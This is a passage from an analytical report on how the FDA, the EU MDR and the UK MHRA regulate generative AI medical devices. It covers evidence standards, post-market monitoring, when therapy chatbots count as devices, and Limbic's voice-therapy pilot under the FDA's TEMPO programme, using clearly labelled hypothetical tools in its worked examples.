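5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow new patients whose care involves the tool, possibly in a randomised trial.

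The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, which is reasonable for a low-risk function. But the alternatives, retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment, can measure how often Tool A is wrong without showing how often a psychiatrist would correct it or wrongly overrule it, because no psychiatrist uses its advice to make decisions in either kind of test. The law firm WSGR reports that, for some devices, the FDA thinks the right thing to test may be the human and the AI working together.

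The result would also depend on what the FDA compares the device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two possible comparisons for many devices, with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of "a median clinician in practice". Suppose Tool A chooses a suitable drug for 85% of patients, a median psychiatrist for 80% and a panel for 95%. The tool would pass if compared with the psychiatrist but fail if compared with the panel.

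WSGR adds that the FDA asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, including delayed specialist review or no intervention. This makes sense where specialists are scarce, since a tool somewhat worse than a psychiatrist may be better than six months without treatment. But it would also set the lowest standard for the patients with the fewest alternatives. The median-clinician standard overlooks the fact that individual doctors make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program can make the same one. A program that is as accurate as the median clinician for each patient may therefore not pose the same risk to a health system.

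### A master file for foundation models

Many device makers will build on a model that another company trained and can change. They may not know what data went into it, and an update could alter their product without their involvement. The FDA suggests that model developers could give this information directly to the agency in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", using its existing programme for confidential information.

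According to Hall Render, such a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing its contents. Reviewers would not have to gather the same facts for every product built on the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any device use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

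The main weakness is that developers need not take part. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large developer may earn little from medical products and see more risk than benefit in sending its training details to a regulator. Device makers could press for a file as a condition of buying access, but a small company has little bargaining power. The commitment to announce updates is probably the most useful part for patient safety, and a device maker could also seek that commitment by contract.

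### The comments

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, health care providers and device companies all took part, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, supports the grid as a way to manage risk and decide how much evidence a maker needs. It does not want the grid to become a new classification system, because the statute already governs a device's class and its route to market. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, so that different companies place similar products in the same part of the grid.

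That request is reasonable, because even Tool A is hard to classify. But the Chamber also warns against abrupt cutoffs that would lead companies to design products to avoid a category, and clear criteria tend to create such cutoffs. Worked examples, combined with evidence requirements that increase gradually, might satisfy both demands.

The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, although a patient may act on the information before the appointment. The Chamber would also replace assessments of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, because a broad label might suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability. The FDA's ten elements could accommodate that change, since most already describe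 specific skills.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Doctors have an interest in this position, but it fits the evidence that they miss many software errors. The AMA, the largest US association of physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

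Before this consultation, around the time of the November 2024 meeting, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to require robust monitoring after sale and notices to users when a device does not perform as intended. It also raised the possibility of a stricter approval system before sale for generative devices below class III. Under that approach, monitoring would add to the evidence before sale instead of replacing part of it.

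### Can monitoring replace evidence before sale?

The FDA asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored it more closely. It describes three forms of monitoring, which detect different things:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes | A model update that makes the device worse on known tests | Any failure the tests don't cover |
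| Independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real outputs | Unexpected errors in actual use | Errors outside the sample, or that reviewers don't recognise |
| Tracking drift in patients, data or the model | A shift away from the conditions of the original tests | Errors present from the start |

Innolitics, which advises device companies and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale examines one version of a product in one group of patients and costs money before the company has any revenue. Monitoring after sale continues as the product and its users change, and it can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells the kind of testing it recommends, but its argument about rare errors is sound.

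Suppose Tool B recommends a dangerously high dose once in every 5,000 recommendations. A study covering 1,000 recommendations would have only an 18% chance of including even one. Now suppose the company sells the tool, patients ask it for 10,000 doses a day, and it makes two such errors daily. Independent clinicians review a random share *s* of the recommendations and recognise a share *r* of the errors they see. On average, the number of errors up to and including the first one they recognise is:

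errors before detection = 1 / (*s* × *r*)

If the clinicians review 1% of recommendations and recognise 60% of the errors they review, patients will have received an average of 167 dangerous doses over about 12 weeks by the time a reviewer first recognises one. If they review 10%, the average is 17 doses over about eight days. These figures are invented, but the formula also shows that at the same review and recognition rates, a rarer error takes longer to find, while the same number of patients, on average, receive a wrong dose by then.

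Other signals could be faster. Some patients would report a severe drop in blood sugar, and the company could have reviewers check every unusually large dose instead of a random sample. But a study headlined in Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee* found that nearly 30% of adverse event reports for devices miss their deadline. Patients may also blame a skipped meal for the drop, and the harm from a poorly chosen antidepressant can take weeks to appear and can look like the illness itself.

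Monitoring is least useful for showing whether a device helps. Patients who improve while using Tool A might have improved anyway, and the three methods provide no comparison group. Lenz notes that existing guidance nevertheless allows the FDA to use data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so.

Monitoring after release is therefore well suited to catching rare faults and the effects of updates, especially since a company can withdraw faulty software from every user within hours. But it is a poor substitute for a trial when nobody knows whether the treatment works, or when a single error can kill.

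The company saves money before sale, while the first patients face risks that a longer study might have found in a smaller group, with informed consent and closer supervision. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. The FDA could reduce the risk to early patients by limiting how many people use a new device at first and requiring clinicians to review every output. In the example, full review would cut the average from 167 dangerous doses to about two, but clinicians would have to do 10,000 reviews a day unless the company started with far fewer patients.

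## When is a chatbot used for therapy a medical device?

A therapy chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or diagnose a mental illness, so two chatbots that hold the same conversation can be classified differently.

Suppose a woman writes late at night that she has not left her flat for a week and thinks she is a failure. The chatbot asks what evidence she has for that thought, then helps her plan a short walk for the next morning. Any of these products might reply in that way, and all of them could run on the same language model:

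- Tool C, which its maker sells as a treatment for depression
- a wellbeing app, which its maker sells for managing stress
- a general assistant, which its maker sells for writing, coding and answering questions, and which many people also use as a therapist

In the United States, Tool C is a device because its maker offers it as a treatment for a disease. The wellbeing app's status depends mainly on the FDA's policy on wellness products. The company behind the general assistant makes no medical claim, so the assistant's status depends on whether the company's knowledge of how people use it counts as intent.

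None of them qualifies for the US exemption for decision support, because the advice goes to the woman rather than to a health care professional. Telling her to discuss it with her therapist would not change that. A version of Tool C that drafted replies for a psychologist to consider might qualify if it also met the other criteria.

### The FDA's wellness policy

In 2016 Congress excluded some wellness software from the definition of a device, in the same Act that exempted decision support. The exclusion covers software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (revised 6 January 2026) explains how the agency reads the exclusion and sets out a policy of enforcement discretion for other low-risk wellness products.

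Under the policy, a maker can claim to improve general health without mentioning any disease, for instance by promoting relaxation or better sleep. It can also link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition if the link is well accepted. In that case it must say that the lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. Several of the FDA's examples concern mental health or use techniques common in therapy:

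| Product or claim | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Software that plays music to relax people and manage stress | Not a device |
| Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness claim |
| Software that coaches breathing and relaxation, which may help people live well with migraine | Wellness claim |
| A product that helps treat an anxiety disorder | Not a wellness claim |
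| A product that treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia | Not a wellness claim |
| A computer game that diagnoses or treats autism | Not a wellness claim |

None of these products is a chatbot. The maker of the wellbeing app could use the wording of the anxiety example, but the software in that example only records daily habits. The FDA could reject the comparison because a conversation that challenges anxious thoughts looks more like a therapy technique than a lifestyle choice.

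The policy also lists features that disqualify a product, whether they appear in its labelling, advertising, user interface or functions. They include references to specific diseases, treatment guidance, and prompts that recommend specific clinical action. The ban on naming diseases is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own examples, which name anxiety and migraine. The ban follows a passage about wearable sensors, so the FDA may have meant it only for those devices. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision contains "a few ambiguities", and this appears to be one.

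If the list does apply to chatbots, it creates a problem for responsible makers, because a wellbeing app should tell a suicidal user to seek emergency help, and that is a prompt for specific clinical action. The policy allows a notice that a professional's evaluation may be helpful, if the notice does not name a condition or recommend treatment. Such a notice suits an odd reading on a fitness tracker better than a suicidal crisis. The FDA would be unlikely to pursue a company for giving out a crisis line's number, but the policy's text does not clearly protect the company.

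Language models also pose a difficulty because users can ask them about anything. If a user asks the app about stopping an antidepressant and it answers, it gives treatment guidance, regardless of how the company advertises it. To stay within the policy, the company would have to restrict what the model discusses as well as its own claims about the app.

The enforcement policy covers only low-risk products. Under the FDA's test, a product is not low-risk if it is invasive or implanted, or uses a technology that may endanger people without regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and electrical brain stimulation, all of which can cause physical harm. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It does regulate computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, so it could argue that a chatbot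 offering the same techniques is not low-risk.

That argument would not apply to every wellbeing app, because Congress did not limit the exclusion to low-risk products. A chatbot that its maker truly intends only for everyday stress is not a device, even if it gives bad advice. The FDA's risk test matters for products that depend on enforcement discretion, such as those that claim to help people live well with anxiety.

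Some software for people with a diagnosis also goes unregulated. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for an advisory meeting that November, gives the example of an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety. The FDA considers the app a device but does not enforce device requirements because the risk is low. A chatbot that offered the same daily skill and then discussed it with the patient for an hour would be much harder to call low-risk.

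### What counts as intent besides a disclaimer?

Makers of wellbeing apps and general assistants can state that their products do not provide therapy. Such a disclaimer is evidence of intended use, but other evidence can outweigh it. Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, what counts is "objective intent", which a company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution may show. For the two products without an open medical claim, the evidence might look like this:

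| Evidence | Wellbeing app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A customer's story about recovering from depression | An advertisement in which a user talks through a panic attack |
| Design | A depression questionnaire every week, followed by exercises chosen from the score | A ready-made "therapist" character |
| Known use | A company survey showing that most subscribers have a diagnosis | Usage data showing millions of conversations about depression |

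The FDA added the words "design or composition" to its intended-use rule in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's analysis, lists other evidence that can show intended use, including internal company documents and a product's "well-known uses and abuses". A chatbot advertised only for stress relief could therefore be classified as a medical device if the company's business plan described it as a cheap replacement for therapists.

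A company's knowledge of how people use its product is the most disputed kind of evidence, and the most important for a general assistant. Under the rule, intent can be shown by people using a product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises it for. The exception is that the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely from a company's knowledge that health care providers use its device in that way, if the device is already authorised or exempt from premarket notification. A general assistant is normally neither, and most people who use it as a therapist are not health care providers, so the exception does not protect its maker.

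Knowing that people use an assistant for therapy does not necessarily make it a device. Under the rule, known use "may" show intent, and the FDA explained in 2021 that some types of evidence are not decisive on their own. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022) argues that any inquiry must look beyond "mere knowledge or awareness". Its paper is about companies that make more of a drug or device because of unapproved uses, but the same reasoning would apply to a product with no approved use. A kitchen knife company knows that some people use its knives as weapons, but it does not intend that use.

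The comparison is weaker if a company shapes its product around the use. If the company notices that users talk about depression and then adds a therapist character, mood tracking and reminders to come back tomorrow, the design supports an inference that it intends the product for therapy, which usage data alone might not support. The FDA's best case against a general assistant would probably combine the company's knowledge of the use with evidence from design or promotion.

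### Tool C in the EU

The MDR defines intent more narrowly, based on the maker's own documents and promotional material. Tool C is a device because its maker offers it as a treatment for depression, which is a medical purpose, and because it does much more with the patient's words than store or transmit them. The general assistant is not a device, and neither is the wellbeing app as long as its maker's material is limited to wellbeing. Under the Snitem judgment, use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a device, and use by patients at home is unlikely to be enough either.

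Tool C's class is less obvious. Rule 11 reserves the higher classes mainly for software that informs medical decisions, so a maker could argue that Tool C belongs in class I because it delivers therapy itself and doesn't inform a decision. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) rejects that reading. Its guidance, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, covers EU law because the MDR still applies in Northern Ireland, and concludes that "almost all" mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa under the MDR.

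The MHRA's reading is better because each reply from Tool C leads the patient to do something about her illness. The Commission's proposed version of Rule 11 would remove most of the doubt because it expressly covers software used for treatment.

Of the higher classes, IIb seems to fit Tool C best, because Tool C treats a serious condition. If a therapist followed the conversations and decided on the treatment, Tool C might only drive that treatment, which would put it in class IIa. If the patient used it alone, the condition could count as critical, and a strict reader could then put Tool C in class III for treating it.

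Rule 22, which the MHRA lists among the rules most relevant to mental health software, can also put a device in class III. It covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. If Tool C scored the woman's depression every week and used the score to choose her next exercises, it would diagnose and treat her in a closed loop, somewhat like an automated insulin pump. It is debatable whether a conversation can be a therapeutic device under this rule, but a maker could avoid the question by having a clinician review the scores.

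### The UK test and inferred purposes

Under the MHRA's guidance, last updated in July 2026, mental health software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose and does enough with data to qualify.

Under the guidance, a product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as treatment or monitoring, for a mental health condition or for symptoms severe enough that a doctor might diagnose one. The guidance lists "AI therapist" as an example of treatment. On the question about data, it distinguishes fixed content from interactive software. An app that lets users choose from ten recorded lessons works like a book and has low functionality. An "AI coach / companion / therapist" that generates its own responses has high functionality, so whether it is a medical device depends entirely on whether its purpose is medical.

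The MHRA defines wellbeing products more narrowly than the FDA does. It treats a product that reduces stress for people with epilepsy as medical, because the users have a diagnosed condition. The FDA accepts software that coaches relaxation to help people live well with migraine as a wellness product. A company could therefore sell much the same app as a wellness product in the US but need to register it as a medical device in the UK.

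The MHRA is also more willing to infer a medical purpose that the maker does not state. One sign of such a purpose is that an app includes the PHQ-9, a nine-question test for depression, and lets people continue whatever their score. Another is that a National Health Service (NHS) programme uses or recommends the app. In one example from the guidance, a product's website mentions only wellbeing, but the company suggests on social media that the product reduces the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it for moderate depression. The maker must then either have the product regulated as a device or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that nobody recommends or uses the product for a medical purpose.

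That choice is demanding but workable for the wellbeing app's maker, who can correct its posts and write to the doctors. The maker of a general assistant could hardly guarantee that none of its users seeks help with depression. Taken literally, the example would make many general assistants medical devices as soon as doctors began recommending them to patients. The MHRA may not have had general assistants in mind, and its guidance is not legislation, so a court might give more weight to what the company itself says.

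### Limbic's certificate and the UK classes

Great Britain, unlike Northern Ireland, still classifies devices under rules based on the older EU directive. Under those rules, software that allows direct diagnosis is in class IIa. Software that neither diagnoses nor controls another device usually falls into class I, where the maker certifies its own product. As a result, a chatbot that assesses patients can need outside approval even if one that only treats them does not.

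The best-known British certificate fits this pattern. In January 2023, Carrington (2023) reported that Limbic Access, a chatbot from the London company Limbic, had reached class IIa. Med-Tech News had earlier reported it in class I (*Limbic achieves UKCA mark for mental health assessment software*). The chatbot does not provide therapy. According to Surrey and Borders Partnership (2023), an NHS trust that uses it, the chatbot greets visitors to a talking-therapy service's website and helps them refer themselves. Limbic says it also asks clinical questions and helps staff prioritise high-risk patients.

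Medical Device Network reports that the auditor, SGS, reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals. Compared with telephone calls and online forms, the chatbot was associated with a 53% improvement in recovery rates and 45% fewer changes of treatment. Patients who choose a chatbot may differ from those who telephone, so the chatbot may not have caused the difference. Any benefit would have come from sending people to the right human therapist. Limbic sold its support for patients between sessions and on waiting lists as separate products, which this certificate does not cover.

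Tool C could be in class I in Great Britain if it treated depression without diagnosing it, but in practice its maker might not gain much from that. The MHRA points out that many app stores do not separate Great Britain from Northern Ireland. A company that sells through such a store must therefore also meet the MDR, which would put Tool C in class IIa or higher.

The British rules may change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are self-declared class I devices, and that the commission thinks some need more scrutiny before use. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system. It also proposes staged authorisation,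 in which a new model would first work under close supervision, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has yet to respond. The MHRA's own project on mental health software runs until autumn 2028, according to its project page, *Digital mental health technology*.

### What the FDA's list shows

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which it updated on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026), writing for a company that makes a mental health app, checked that version and found 1,614 entries, none of which was a generative product for a mental health condition.

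The list is not complete, however. The FDA compiles it mainly by searching for AI-related terms in device classifications and the published summaries of its decisions. The search can miss a device whose summary does not mention AI, and UpDoc's summary does not mention a language model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date of the latest decision on the FDA's list, so the list does not include any later authorisations.

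In a November 2025 briefing, the FDA wrote that it had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health uses. That statement is more accurate for AI that treats mental illness than for AI that helps diagnose it. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list, and the same briefing counts such aids as digital mental health devices.

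By that date the FDA had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that do not use AI. Some are digital therapeutics, meaning software that delivers a treatment. Rejoyn, which the FDA cleared in 2024, is a six-week programme for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. It combines exercises in recognising and remembering facial expressions with short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The FDA cleared Motivista, known during development as CT-155, on 30 July 2026. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) describes it as a prescription smartphone treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Patients use it alongside clinician-managed outpatient care.

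Each of these products treats a named condition in a defined group of patients, with a clinician in charge. Their content is largely fixed, so an FDA reviewer can read the lessons, and patients later receive much the same treatment the company tested. With a language model, two patients in the same trial could receive noticeably different therapy, and a later version of the model could change the therapy again.

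The difference also makes trials harder to design. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects a control group that uses a sham app. The sham should match the real app except for the part meant to treat the illness. For Rejoyn's facial exercises, a company can replace the task with one that should have no effect. For Tool C, the designer would have to decide which part of a sympathetic conversation is the treatment. A sham chatbot that listened kindly might help patients, but they would easily recognise the sham if it didn't listen kindly.

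### Should predictable use be enough?

The case for regulating general assistants starts with how many people use them for support. *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), published by the British therapists' association BACP, cites a BACP survey in which almost half of young adults used AI instead of reaching out to a real person about their mental health. In another BACP survey, one in five therapists reported that children had received harmful mental health advice from AI. The second figure counts therapists who had seen a case, so it does not show how often the advice is harmful. BACP also has an interest in the results, because its members compete with chatbots. Even so, the surveys make it hard to describe therapeutic use as a rare accident.

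NCPS, a British body for counsellors and psychotherapists, told the MHRA that regulation should consider "how systems are actually used and relied on in reality", as well as their stated purpose. People who cannot get an appointment may depend on a product labelled as wellbeing support, and the label does not reduce their risk. EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* reports that, after a workshop with more than 30 experts, the World Health Organization also said governments and industry should address both general AI tools and those aimed at mental health. Its recommendations, as reported, do not say that such tools should be medical devices.

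If a hypothetical assistant has 200 million users and 1% of them treat it as a therapist, it effectively has two million patients. Tool C might have 20,000. Regulators applying device law would examine Tool C closely because its maker was open about its purpose, but they would leave the much larger service alone. That would give the next company a reason to avoid making any medical claim.

One argument against treating a general assistant as a medical device is that people should be free to obtain general information. Anyone may publish a book about cognitive behavioural therapy, and the MHRA leaves an app that works like a book outside device law. A general assistant that explains the same ideas seems to deserve the same freedom. This argument is convincing when a student asks how the therapy works, but less so when the assistant applies the method to one person's thoughts every night for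 months, because the assistant, unlike a book, can misjudge how ill that person is.

Regulating assistants by how people use them is also difficult in practice. The Washington Legal Foundation's objection to relying on a company's mere knowledge of how its product is used is especially strong for a product that people can ask about anything. If enough therapeutic use made an assistant a device, a regulator would have to choose a threshold, and a company could cross it without changing anything. Companies might also stop studying how people use their products, because the findings could become evidence against them. That would be bad for safety, since the research could reveal which conversations go wrong.

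Other people fear losing help they value. The FDA's briefing notes that users like the privacy and convenience of chatbots, and that many of the 57.8 million American adults with a mental illness do not get consistent treatment. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association sees potential value in well-designed, purpose-built tools, but points to reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm and suicide. A company facing device rules might make its assistant refuse to discuss depression, and someone with no therapist would then lose a source of support when they ask for it. How much weight this concern deserves depends on whether general assistants help more people than they harm, which cannot be judged from their popularity.

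Stanford researchers who studied people drawn into delusions by long chatbot conversations propose a middle course, in which the law would designate therapeutic products separately from general-purpose models. Chatbots would have to refer users in crisis to suitable help and could not present themselves as licensed therapists. Developers would also have to report on their safety measures and let outside auditors examine their models.

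The FDA normally assesses each function of a product separately, but a language model has no separate therapy function to assess, because the same model writes poems and discusses panic attacks. A company could create that separation itself. Its assistant could give general information, respond to emergencies, and refer anyone who wanted continuing treatment for depression to a product like Tool C, whose maker had accepted the duties of a device manufacturer. This seems more workable than turning the whole assistant into a medical device. The difficult cases would be people who did not want to switch, perhaps because they had already told the assistant their story.

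## On what terms has the FDA let a language model deliver therapy?

Since late August 2026, a language model has been offering therapy by telephone to some Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The FDA has not authorised the product, Limbic's Unpacked, but has agreed not to enforce certain device rules as long as the company uses it in one Medicare payment programme, has clinicians supervise it and reports data on the results.

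### What the FDA's advisers recommended

Nine months earlier, on 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The committee is made up of outside experts, and its advice does not bind the agency. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product they considered, a language model that imitates a conversation with a therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depressive disorder who has refused therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home.

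The FDA then asked about versions with less supervision, and about younger patients. The committee's answers, taken from that summary and the FDA's minutes, were roughly these:

| Version | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription only, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but needs strong trials and close monitoring |
| Sold without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence equivalent to supervised use |
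| Sold without a prescription, and diagnoses depression itself | Much riskier; needs extensive randomised trials and close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk |
| Prescription only, for patients aged 21 or younger | Needs continuous clinician oversight and large trials in that age group |

Committee members wanted trials to compare the device with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so benefits that come from attention or hope can be mistaken for effects of the software. The committee also wanted trials to measure both patients' scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and how well they function in daily life, and to count how often the device misses a safety event. It supported testing in steps, beginning with clinician oversight.

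To reduce the device's risks, the committee wanted a professional to examine each patient before prescribing it, partly to check for other conditions, such as substance use, that could be contributing to the symptoms. It also wanted the professional and patient to agree in advance on a plan in case the symptoms worsen. The device could also have a one-tap button for emergency help. According to the minutes, the committee thought that current AI systems cannot reliably detect suicide risk, which is one reason it was wary of devices that diagnose depression without a clinician. Members wanted the labelling to tell users that they are not talking to a human, what the device is for, who may prescribe it, how their data will be used and what to do in a crisis, and to warn them about overuse. Tom Maddox, one of the participants, doubted that reminders alone could overcome automation bias and suggested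 that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

Dr Liran, another participant, asked how to prevent companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few people. Chase Chick, who heads a company whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concerns, answered that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The committee's recorded advice includes no staffing number.

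### How TEMPO works

On 5 December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, or TEMPO. It accompanies ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026 and pays providers to manage chronic conditions using technology. A provider's pay depends on whether its patients measurably improve. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the provider is also expected to send updates to the patient's referring physician, who can collect a fee for sharing in the care.

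Devices used in ACCESS normally need FDA authorisation for that use. Under TEMPO, a maker without that authorisation can ask for enforcement discretion. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires the maker to be a US entity and the device to be for use alongside "clinician-supervised outpatient treatment" of a condition that ACCESS covers, such as depression or anxiety. The device must not present a potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. If the maker offers the device outside ACCESS, the ordinary rules apply.

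The FDA may choose not to enforce, among other rules, premarket authorisation and the investigational device requirements that normally govern studies of unauthorised products. Makers can also ask it not to enforce the federal rules on informed consent and ethics review, according to the FDA's notice creating the pilot. The agency settles the details with each maker, so the general terms do not show whether it agreed to this for Limbic. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports a separate requirement for enhanced patient consent when a provider uses a TEMPO device. That would protect patients' right to refuse, but it would not replace an ethics board, which judges whether the risk is acceptable before anyone asks a patient to take it.

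In return, the maker must collect, monitor and report data on how the device performs in real use. The FDA asks candidates for performance goals, a statistical plan, a plan to reduce risks to patients and a schedule of interim reports, for instance every six months. It expects them to eventually apply for authorisation using the data.

The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists those selected by 21 August 2026:

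| Company | Product | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Screening for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and improving blood sugar control |
| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS | Helping clinicians adjust blood pressure medication |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Therapy by voice agent for depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | Smartphone app | Support for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

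Selection for the pilot is little evidence that a product works. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for these uses. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) goes further than the FDA's statement and concludes that the agency has accepted Limbic's clinical evidence as sufficient for the market. Under the pilot's terms, the agency considers whether there is a "reasonable expectation" that a device could benefit patients, a much lower standard than the one for authorisation.

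The FDA must consider Unpacked a medical device, because it selected Unpacked for TEMPO and only medical devices are eligible. This answers one legal question about Tool C, the therapy chatbot, but Unpacked's risk class remains open until Limbic applies for authorisation.

### What happens on a call

Unpacked delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in scheduled 20-minute calls, and patients can also ring to check in at any hour. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that patients need only a landline, and that Limbic waives their share of the cost.

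Limbic surrounds the language model with other software, which the company calls a cognitive layer. When the patient says something, this layer first checks for signs of risk and passes the patient to a human if it finds any. Otherwise it estimates the patient's state of mind and writes narrow instructions for the language model, which drafts a reply. The layer then checks whether the draft is safe and follows the instructions before the patient hears it.

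Innolitics lists the groups that Unpacked excludes:

- people with suicidal thoughts
- people with a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder
- people over 80 who show signs of frailty

Patients must also speak English, according to MedTech Dive.

### What the FDA requires and what Limbic promises

Much of what the public knows about Unpacked's supervision comes from the company. Limbic's press release, carried by City AM, promises considerably more than the FDA's published terms demand:

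| Subject | FDA's published terms for TEMPO | Limbic's account of Unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment | Licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, and can adjust or take over the treatment |
| Emergencies | A plan that sufficiently reduces risks to patients | Clinicians receive safety alerts in real time and respond to immediate danger |
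| Staffing | No limit on patients per clinician | No figure given |
| Data | Real-world performance, with interim reports | Outcomes, safety and how patients use the service |

Limbic may have written its alerts and reviews into the risk plan it gave the FDA, in which case the agency could object if the company dropped them. But the pilot's general terms would allow another therapy product to enter with much less supervision than Limbic describes.

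The clinicians work for a medical group that Limbic set up to take part in ACCESS. Limbic therefore makes the device, employs the clinicians who supervise it and earns more if patients' scores improve. That gives it a strong reason to want good results, and some reason to be slow to conclude that a patient needs more expensive care elsewhere.

Limbic's way of finding patients also affects safety. Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* is a sales page for groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost of Medicare patients. It proposes to find suitable patients in insurance claims and enrol them in their physician's name, with the physician's approval and a period in which patients can opt out. The advisory committee wanted a professional to examine each patient first. Claims data may not reveal suicidal thoughts that a patient has never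 mentioned to a doctor, and a physician who approves names from a list may not have examined those patients, so Limbic's staff would have to examine them at the start of treatment.

### How many patients can one clinician supervise?

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that AI allows the company to "massively increase" the number of patients it supports. Neither Harper nor the company's press release gives a ratio. The number depends mainly on what a clinician does when reviewing a session:

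patients per clinician = review time per week / (sessions per patient per week × review time per session)

Suppose a clinician spends 30 hours a week on reviews and each patient has one 20-minute call. The review time is invented, but the length of the call is not.

| What the clinician does | Time per patient each week | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Conducts a 50-minute session without AI | 50 minutes | 36 |
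| Listens to the whole AI session | 20 minutes | 90 |
| Reads the transcript | 10 minutes | 180 |
| Reads a summary and the latest scores | 2 minutes | 900 |

A clinician who listened to every call in full would spend as much time as if she had held the calls herself, so a large increase in capacity requires lighter review. A two-minute review could still reveal that a patient's scores were getting worse or that calls had stopped. But if software wrote the summary, it would probably leave out anything the software had failed to detect.

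Harper describes Medicare's ACCESS rates as low and says the use of technology to cut costs is "almost baked into" them. Such rates favour large caseloads, but paying for results should discourage caseloads so large that patients generally stop improving. It offers less protection against a missed emergency, because one patient in crisis hardly changes the average result for a thousand patients.

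### Review after a session

Reviewing a session afterwards is weaker oversight than approving a treatment beforehand. A psychiatrist using Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, can reject a bad suggestion before it affects anyone. In a phone conversation, a bad reply reaches the patient before the clinician can review it, so the clinician can only correct the next session.

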